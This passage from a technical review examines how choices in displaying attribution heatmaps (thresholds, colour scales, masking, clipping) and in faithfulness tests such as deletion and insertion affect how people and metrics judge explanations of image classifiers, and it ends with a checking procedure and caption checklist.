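Part of the effect follows from the design of the experiment. Suppose every object pixel has a value of 0.9 and every background pixel 0.1. The nine thresholds came from nine equal intervals between 0 and 1, so at least seven of them would produce the same mask. Anyone who accepted one of these would presumably accept them all. If the values were spread evenly, each threshold would show a different region, and only a few would match the object.

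The evidence is also uneven. In the analysis of how many versions people accepted, the overall effect was small and could have been zero, though it was clearer for maps that spilled over the object. In a second analysis, which looked at the individual versions people chose, the effect was strong for both masks and contours. Viewers could therefore favor an attribution method whose maps have clean edges even if it is no more faithful to the model.

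### How the displayed range changes the verdict

In the second analysis, the most acceptable threshold also depended on how the map failed to fit the object. It was lowest for maps that covered too little of the object and highest for maps that extended beyond it, as expected, because raising the threshold shrinks the visible region. A designer who chooses the threshold after seeing the object can therefore make the same attributions appear to fit better.

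Zhao and colleagues report that the lower limit of the colour scale has the strongest influence on how people read heatmaps. They also found that people responded similarly to ranges with the same midpoint, such as 0 to 1 and 0.4 to 0.6. These findings are hard to reconcile, because those two ranges have quite different lower limits. Viewers may have taken the middle of the colour scale as the edge of the highlighted region. If so, moving the midpoint would matter more than widening the range.

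These results all come from smooth maps, each judged against one object by people with little or no background in AI. *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends* (2026) warns against general rankings of displays. It argues that the best colour scale depends on visual features that emerge from the particular data, even when the task and data type stay the same. The advantage of contours over masks might well disappear on a speckled map from integrated gradients.

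### Colour scales and visual clarity

Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *See What I Mean?*, changed only the colour scale. They showed 455 online workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk 16 photographs with heatmaps and asked whether the network had labelled each photograph correctly. Each participant saw one attribution method in three colour scales: blue-white-red, a similar scale called Coolwarm, and Cividis, designed for people with colour-vision deficiencies.

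Participants were right 51.4 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing, but their average confidence was 73 per cent. If the published figures count "correct" as the positive answer, participants accepted 70 per cent of the correct labels and 67 per cent of the wrong ones.

The 78 participants who reported a visual impairment, mostly colour blindness, were about as accurate as the others but felt less confident and reported more effort. Unexpectedly, this gap was wider with Cividis than with blue-white-red. Labarta and colleagues conclude that colour scales affect how people experience the task but not how well they perform.

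The second half of that conclusion is weak. The published tests compare impaired with unimpaired viewers within each colour scale, not one scale with another. When everyone is close to guessing, a real difference between scales would also be hard to detect. The first half has a problem too. The table lists the same group sizes for every scale, but the gap in confidence is larger for Cividis than for blue-white-red (0.46 against 0.30) and less statistically significant. That shouldn't happen with equal groups, so the Cividis figures probably come from fewer people.

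Viewers may trust an explanation more when its picture is less clear. In *Designing for Confidence*, Karran, Demazure and colleagues (2022) showed people explanations at three levels of visual clarity, either over the photograph or beside it. They tested 206 people online and 19 in a laboratory, where they measured pupil size to estimate mental effort. Low clarity increased trust, although they had expected clear pictures to inspire more confidence. The low-clarity pictures marked individual pixels, which made them more detailed but also more cluttered.

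The ophthalmologists preferred clean outlines, so the picture people like best may not be the one that makes them trust the system most. This comparison is rough, because the attributions may have changed along with the clarity in the study by Karran and colleagues, who describe their three displays as different "attribution models".

### Masked photographs and line drawings

Zhang and colleagues compared heatmaps and masked photographs with line drawings, including those from SketchXplain, their system for explaining a classifier's answer with a sketch. They showed 176 people pictures of faces for a fraction of a second, sometimes only 33 milliseconds, and asked which of six expressions each picture conveyed. The researchers counted an answer as right if it matched the classifier's label.

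Participants did worst with the heatmaps, which were shown without the photograph. They tended to answer "neutral" whatever the expression, and longer viewing didn't help. They did better with masked photographs. At 33 milliseconds, they matched the network's label more often with a SketchXplain drawing than with the full photograph, but the full photograph worked best when they had more time.

The comparison between heatmaps and masked photographs comes closest to isolating the effect of the display, since both use Grad-CAM. But only the masked photographs showed any of the face, and viewers can't recognise a smile from a heatmap's colours alone. Like the interviews about facial expressions, this result is better evidence for showing the photograph than for masking it.

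The sketches differ from the other pictures in content as well as style. An extra component in SketchXplain identifies and locates facial muscle movements, such as a raised eyebrow. SketchXplain then adjusts the strokes to match both the photograph and the name of the predicted expression. If the classifier wrongly labelled a sad face "happy", this adjustment would make the drawing look at least slightly happier. Viewers might then recognise the expression quickly and find the wrong answer more convincing. Zhang and colleagues present the sketches as plausible rationalisations, not as a record of the network's inner workings. They did not test whether sketches help people catch the network's mistakes.

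They also interviewed ten people without clinical training who looked for signs of melanoma, such as variation in colour, in photographs of skin lesions. One participant complained that the uneven shading in a masked photograph "misleads me into thinking the lesion has color variation". This can happen because masking multiplies the brightness of each point by its mask value. If two points on a lesion both have a brightness of 150 but mask values of 1 and 0.6, they appear at 150 and 90, and the viewer sees a dark patch that isn't on the skin. Only one participant reported this problem, but it could affect any masked image in which shading has a medical meaning.

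### What preference and perceived fit can show

Participants in these experiments chose a favourite picture, judged how well a picture fit an object, named an expression or guessed whether a label was right. None of these tasks directly measured faithfulness to the attribution. To measure it directly, researchers could ask viewers which of two regions had the higher attribution, or by how much, and compare their answers with the attribution values.

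Some researchers ask people to judge the accuracy of heatmaps. In a user study for *MorphoSHAP* (2026), which introduces a new attribution method, 43 participants saw heatmaps from four methods and chose the "clearest and most accurate explanation". The instructions told them to favour heatmaps that accurately identified the relevant pixels. But participants could not know which pixels were relevant to the network, only which ones looked relevant to them, so the study was a reasonable test of clarity but not of accuracy.

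A faithful map can look wrong regardless of how it is drawn, for example because it explains a different label from the one the viewer has in mind. Zhao and colleagues made maps for each photograph's five highest-scoring labels, which gave them a useful range of good and bad fits. A map for the label "cowboy hat" should highlight the hat, even if the researcher has outlined the dog wearing it.

The viewer may also have a different comparison in mind from the one the map explains. Elisha and colleagues give the example of a map that highlights a husky's fur. The texture may explain why the network chose "husky" over "shih-tzu", but it is irrelevant to why the animal is a dog and not a cat. A viewer thinking about dogs and cats could reject a map that correctly explains the choice between breeds.

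Finally, the map may look wrong because the model is wrong, as with the notch that clipping brought out in the retinal photograph. A doctor filling in the questionnaire could reasonably tick "highlighted irrelevant features", and the clipped map would lose a point for revealing a fault in the model. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity, and add that a feature doctors consider irrelevant might be a useful sign that they have not learned to recognise.

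The doctors' complaints about irrelevant features are therefore poor evidence that clipping distorted the attributions. Clipping can make a weak attribution look too strong relative to the highest ones, but it can't create one where there was none.

A map that fits an object well can also mislead viewers. Zhao and colleagues describe a case in which the map covers a beagle but the network's answer is "grass". A viewer who sees the dog highlighted would expect "beagle".

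Sundararajan and colleagues defend their use of preference by arguing that the pictures are for people and that there was no correct answer to compare them with. This is reasonable up to a point, since a picture that doctors ignore can't help them. The doctors' reasons are more useful to a designer than the overall vote, because they separate omissions from clutter. Complaints about too many highlights suggest a gentler setting, for example, but a two-to-one vote against clipping gives little indication of what to change.

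### Confirmation bias

Tuning a display to please experts can hide cases where the model and the expert disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues describe two opposite dangers, using terms from research on automation. The first is "disuse", where people may stop looking at a picture because it is too cluttered. The second is "misuse", where a picture that selectively highlights the features experts already consider important may encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that supports what one already believes.

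Suppose the bleeds in a retinal photograph have mask values of about 0.8 and the notch has a value of 0.3. Doctors complain about the notch, so the designer hides everything below 0.4. The bleeds remain visible and the ratings improve. The network still uses the notch, but the picture now suggests that it relies on the same features as a doctor. If the notch leads to the wrong grade for another patient, the doctor will see only plausible lesions highlighted and may accept the grade.

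Sundararajan and colleagues tried to reduce this risk by choosing a task in which doctors could readily identify all the relevant signs. The doctors also graded each photograph before they saw any attributions. These precautions protect the initial diagnosis better than the comparison of pictures, because a doctor who has just graded an eye as severely diseased may prefer whichever picture supports that grade.

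They argue that confirmation bias is a danger but do not test for it. A test would need cases in which the model is known to be wrong. Researchers could show some doctors a display tuned to expert taste and others an untuned one, and count how often each group accepted the wrong answer. Labarta and colleagues included wrong labels, and their participants accepted most of them. But the study had no comparison group without heatmaps, so we can't tell whether the heatmaps encouraged this.

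Giving viewers control over the display doesn't remove the problem. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a slider for coverage, which a doctor could use to look for missing features but also to hide unwelcome ones. Zhao and colleagues built a prototype for designers that combines a slider with a bar chart showing predictions of whether people will think the map fits the object at each setting. A designer could use the chart to spot settings that are likely to mislead, but someone could also use it to choose whichever setting wins the most agreement. A sensible precaution is to choose the settings on one group of images and keep them fixed for all the others, including those where the result looks odd.

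## Checking a picture against its attribution

Papers that introduce an attribution method usually support it with a score from a faithfulness test. That test does not use the picture, so the picture needs a separate check.

### What deletion and insertion tests measure

Petsiuk and colleagues popularised the two most common tests, deletion and insertion. Both begin by sorting the pixels from the highest attribution to the lowest. Deletion replaces the pixels in that order, for example with black, and runs the classifier after each step. Insertion starts from a fully replaced image, often a blurred copy, and restores the original pixels in the same order. Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, define the deletion score for an image of N pixels as

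deletion score = (1/N) · Σ f(photograph with its top k pixels replaced)

where f is the probability of the class and the sum runs over k from 1 to N. A low score is good, because it means that the probability fell quickly. The insertion score averages the probability over the restored images in the same way, and a high score is good.

The deletion and insertion scores use the attributions only to sort the pixels, so any strictly increasing rescaling leaves both scores unchanged. Squaring the attributions in the hundred-pixel example turns 100, 20 and 2 into 10,000, 400 and 4. The order is the same, but in an unclipped heatmap the nine middle pixels drop from a brightness of 51 to 10, which is close to black. Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022), in *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*, rescaled a saliency map of a bird photograph to make four maps, from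 diffuse to sharply focused, and all four had identical scores on both metrics.

Schinagl and colleagues train a network to produce attributions that rank pixels in the order that gives the best deletion and insertion scores. They train it by comparing its attributions with evenly spaced target values, so the sizes of the attributions may reflect rank more than amount of influence. If so, even a picture that displayed the attributions in exact proportion would not show how much more one region matters than another.

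Gomez and colleagues propose a measure that does use the sizes of the attributions, the correlation between each region's attribution and the drop in the class score from masking that region. For five methods applied to one bird classifier, the correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.57. When the researchers instead restored regions of a blurred image, the correlations were all slightly negative. They point out that nobody designed these methods to have this property. Still, the results suggest that viewers shouldn't read "twice as bright" as "twice the effect on the score", even when the picture is faithful to the attribution.

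The ranking in the test may also differ from the ranking in the figure. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) sorts pixels by magnitude or by signed value, depending on the method's convention. If a paper tests signed values but draws absolute ones, a pixel with an attribution of −40 comes last in the test but may be the brightest in the figure.

### A five-pixel check

Suppose a photograph has five pixels, with these brightnesses and mask values:

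| Pixel | Brightness | Mask value | Brightness in the masked image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.0 | 10 |
| 2 | 250 | 0.2 | 50 |
| 3 | 120 | 0.5 | 60 |
| 4 | 30 | 0.8 | 24 |
| 5 | 200 | 0.1 | 20 |

The most important pixel is the darkest in the masked image. From most to least important, the pixels rank 1, 4, 3, 2, 5 in the mask. In the masked image they rank 5, 2, 1, 3, 4. The differences are −4, 2, 2, −1 and 1, and their squares add up to 26, so the Spearman rank correlation is

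ρ = 1 − (6 · 26)/(5 · (5² − 1)) = −0.3

A viewer who took brightness for importance would do slightly worse than someone who guessed.

The attributions behind this picture could still do perfectly on a deletion test. Suppose each pixel contributes its mask value to the score, for a total of 2.6, and replacing a pixel removes its contribution. Deleting the pixels in order of the mask gives scores of 1.6, 0.8, 0.3, 0.1 and 0, which average 0.56, the lowest possible value. Deleting them in order of displayed brightness gives 2.1, 1.9, 1.1, 1.0 and 0, which average 1.22, higher than the 1.04 expected from a random order.

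Other ways of drawing the same mask do less damage to the order:

| Display | Values for pixels 1 to 5 | Rank correlation with the mask |
|---|---|---|
| Square root | 1.00, 0.45, 0.71, 0.89, 0.32 | 1 |
| Clipped at 0.5 and rescaled | 1, 0.4, 1, 1, 0.2 | 0.89 |
| Binary mask at 0.5 | 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0.87 |
| Masked image on black | 10, 50, 60, 24, 20 | −0.3 |

The square root has a perfect correlation even though it shrinks the ratio between the highest and lowest values from 10 to about 3. Clipping ties the top three pixels, and the binary mask also ties the bottom two. With these ties, the score from a deletion test on the displayed values would depend on which tied pixels the software removed first. For the binary mask, the average score could range from 0.56 to 0.78.

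An attribution can contain ties even before it is made into a picture. *Attribution Through the Decoder* (2026) found that discarding negative values left 6 to 50 per cent of pixels with an attribution of exactly zero. Once a deletion test has removed the other pixels, it has to remove these in an arbitrary order.

### FullGrad's two ways of processing a map

*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019) is an early study that measured how the usual processing steps affect test results. It introduced FullGrad, which adds gradient times input to a series of maps from the network's inner layers. Before adding the maps, the standard version takes absolute values, rescales each map to between 0 and 1 and enlarges it to the size of the photograph. A simpler version only enlarges the maps.

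The standard version of FullGrad did well on two tests. The first test blacked out the pixels of ImageNet photographs that each method ranked least important. The output changed less with FullGrad's ranking than with those of the other methods. The second test removed the most important pixels from a set of small photographs and trained a new classifier on what was left. The new classifier was least accurate when FullGrad had chosen the pixels, which suggests that FullGrad had found useful ones. The simpler version did worse on both tests.

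The order reversed on a task that depends on the signs of the attributions, which was to turn a handwritten 8 into a 3 by erasing the pixels that counted for "8" and against "3". Srinivas and Fleuret measured how far this moved the network's output towards "3", so higher scores are better. FullGrad scored 8.3 with absolute values and 12.9 without them, while the plain gradient scored 11.9. Scores varied so much between images, with standard deviations of about 20, that the gap would be hard to see in any single image.

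They then blacked out the least important pixels of the digits, and absolute values helped again. With half the pixels removed, the output changed by 6 per cent with absolute values and 19 per cent without. Integrated gradients did best, with no change. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the method suits digits because their pixels are either black or white and removed pixels are set to black. With a black baseline, black pixels get zero attribution, so they are among the first to be removed, and blacking them out leaves the image unchanged.

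The FullGrad paper recommends choosing the processing according to the test that matters most for the application. That is reasonable advice for choosing attributions, which the processing changes in FullGrad because it happens before the layers' maps are added. A pixel with +5 in one layer's map and −5 in another's gets 0 without absolute values and 10 with them, before any rescaling. The advice is less useful for choosing a picture, since neither kind of test measures what a viewer can read from it. Authors should at least state whether they tested the same version they drew.

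### How the replacement image changes the ranking

A deletion test has to put something in place of the pixels it removes, and black makes the test blind to black objects. In the two-pixel detector, F = x₂ · (1 − x₁), painting the black ball (x₁) black changes nothing, so a test with black replacement gives its best score to a map that ranks the background first. Painting pixels white reverses the result:

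| Order of deletion | Deletion score, black replacement | Deletion score, white replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Background, then ball | 0 | 0.5 |
| Ball, then background | 0.5 | 0 |

Integrated gradients with a black baseline gives the ball zero attribution, and a deletion test that replaces pixels with black would support that zero. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* reports a similar match on 1,000 photographs, where a blurred baseline did especially well when the test removed pixels by blurring them.

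Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, tested a standard ImageNet classifier on 14,000 explanations with 11 kinds of replacement for deleted pixels, including noise, single colours, local averages and shuffled pixels. The ranking of attribution methods by deletion score changed considerably with the replacement, so a researcher could favour a method by choosing a replacement that suits it.

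Rankings by insertion score were much more stable, but Picard and colleagues argue that this stability is misleading. Insertion starts from an image whose pixels have all been replaced, which is unlike anything the network saw in training. On average, 80 per cent of the insertion score came from images that were still far from the training data, whereas most of the deletion score came from images that still resembled it. Insertion may therefore mostly reward methods that quickly restore something the network recognises.

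They also show that the problem occurs even in a linear model. With black replacement, the best order ranks each pixel by its weight times its value, as gradient times input does. If the test adds random noise to pixels instead, the best order depends only on the weights, and they conclude that the plain gradient is optimal. The printed proof seems to have a sign error, because their noise is always positive and raises the score wherever the weight is positive. Reversing the plain gradient's order would therefore give the lowest deletion score. The broader point still holds, because the best order depends on pixel values with black replacement but not with added noise.

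One proposed remedy subtracts the deletion score from the insertion score. Picard and colleagues found that rankings by this combined measure still depended on the replacement image. They instead generate a replacement image for each network by adjusting an image until the network's second-to-last layer gives no response. This removed information while staying closer to the training data than existing replacements did. Using one such image in all tests would make results comparable, but would not prove that the resulting ranking is correct.

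Networks that process an image as separate patches allow a cleaner solution, because the software can leave a patch out of the calculation instead of replacing it. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* tried this on breast scans and compared it with three kinds of replacement. With extreme black values, the six attribution methods had almost the same deletion scores (0.346 to 0.358) as a random order (0.355). When the software left patches out, the difference was much larger, with the methods scoring between 0.336 and 0.417 and the random order scoring 0.512.

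The study concludes that rankings depend strongly on the replacement, but it gives little evidence that the top of the ranking changes. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout, a method for patch-based networks, were the best two in every case and usually scored within 0.01 of each other, but their maps for scans without lesions looked noticeably different. The study covers one network, which classified only 57 per cent of the test scans correctly, and its solution doesn't apply to networks that can't skip patches.

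*Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) found that researchers calculated scores on these tests inconsistently and that the resulting rankings could be untrustworthy. A good score is still some evidence that the attributions are faithful to the model, especially if it holds up under several replacements.

### A procedure for judging a figure

Anyone with the attributions and the drawing code can check the picture without rerunning the classifier. In the first three steps, the display limits should stay as they were in the real figure, because recalculating them may hide the effect being tested.

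1. Draw a constant map. Give every pixel the same attribution, at about half the upper limit. A separate heatmap should come out as one flat colour. A masked image shows the whole photograph at half brightness, and every edge in it comes from the photograph. Anything that looks equally striking in the real figure may have nothing to do with the attributions.

2. Draw a known test pattern. Payne and colleagues used one with positive and negative values to expose the effect of multiplying by the photograph. A fuller pattern could include a ramp of equal steps, a single bright pixel, a small patch, neighbouring values of +4 and −4, and a pixel whose channels are +3, −2 and −1. The ramp shows where clipping begins and whether equal steps look equal. The other parts show whether the routine loses small features, cancels signs or merges channels.

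3. Invert the photograph but keep the attributions. Replace each brightness x with 255 − x and draw the picture again. The five-pixel masked image changes from 10, 50, 60, 24, 20 to about 245, 1, 68, 180, 6, and its rank correlation with the mask jumps from −0.3 to 0.9. A display that is faithful to the attribution would give the same ranking both times. Running the classifier on the inverted photograph would defeat the purpose, because the attributions would change too.

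4. Compute the rank correlation and the coverage. Compare the displayed brightness with the size of the attributions, leaving out any large area where both are zero, since shared zeros inflate the correlation. For coverage, state how bright a pixel must be to count as visible. If that is 30, the five-pixel masked image shows only pixels 2 and 3, which hold 0.7 of the 2.6 total, or 27 per cent. A plain heatmap of the same mask would show 96 per cent.

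5. Vary the percentile. Draw the map without clipping and with limits at the 99.9th, 99th and 95th percentiles. If a feature appears at only one setting, the text shouldn't treat it as a finding without saying so.

The numbers in the fourth step need some care. If a display keeps the order of the pixels but ties some of them, its rank correlation with attributions that had no ties is

ρ = √(1 − Σ(t³ − t)/(n³ − n))

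where n is the number of pixels, t is the size of each tied group, and the sum runs over the groups. In an image of a million pixels, clipping at the 99th percentile ties 10,000 of them, and ρ is still 0.9999995. The correlation over the whole image therefore can't detect clipping, even though all differences among the top 10,000 pixels have gone. Calculating it again for the top 1 per cent alone solves this, since the software will find no variation in the displayed values. A binary mask of the top 1 per cent has a correlation of only 0.17, because it also ties the other 990,000 pixels.

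Rank correlation also ignores size, as the square root example showed. Plotting displayed brightness against attribution reveals both problems. A proportional display gives a straight line through zero, clipping gives a line that flattens, and a masked image gives scattered points.

The constant map is also a useful check on numerical tests. Some tests multiply the photograph by the map and measure how well the classifier still recognises it. *DANCE* (2020) warns that a map with the value 1 everywhere would get the best score on such a test, because it leaves the photograph unchanged. To prevent this, the paper keeps the same number of pixels for every method.

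None of these steps shows whether a map is specific to its photograph. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) notes that applied papers on detecting AI-generated images typically print only a few maps. Readers then can't tell whether a map is informative or just highlights parts that are highlighted in every image, such as the centre. Drawing one photograph's map over several other photographs would help. If the map looks just as convincing there, its fit to the original is weak evidence that it is informative.

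### What the caption should state

Most readers have neither the attributions nor the code, so they depend on the caption. It should state:

- the attribution method, with settings such as the number of steps;
- the baseline, by colour;
- the class, its score, and whether this is a raw score or a probability;
- how the software combined the colour channels and treated the signs, in the order it did so;
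- the clipping rule and the resulting limit, and whether a percentage refers to pixels or to total attribution;
- the scale, including the colour for zero and whether other images share the limits;
- the backdrop, or the opacity and colouring of any photograph under the map.

The checklist by Sarpong and Commey covers much of this. For one of its ten items, authors report whether they have taken absolute values, normalised, clipped, smoothed, thresholded or recoloured the attributions before display. These details are easy to forget, though. In their worked example for an image classifier, Sarpong and Commey wrote only that the attributions are at pixel level for that item.

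A complete caption can be short, as in this example for an invented figure: "We computed integrated gradients (300 steps, black baseline) for the probability of 'fireboat', which was 0.90. We summed the signed values across channels and set negative totals to zero. We clipped the result at the 99th percentile of this image's pixels (0.0002), then scaled it linearly from zero. We multiplied the photograph by this mask and show it on a black background."
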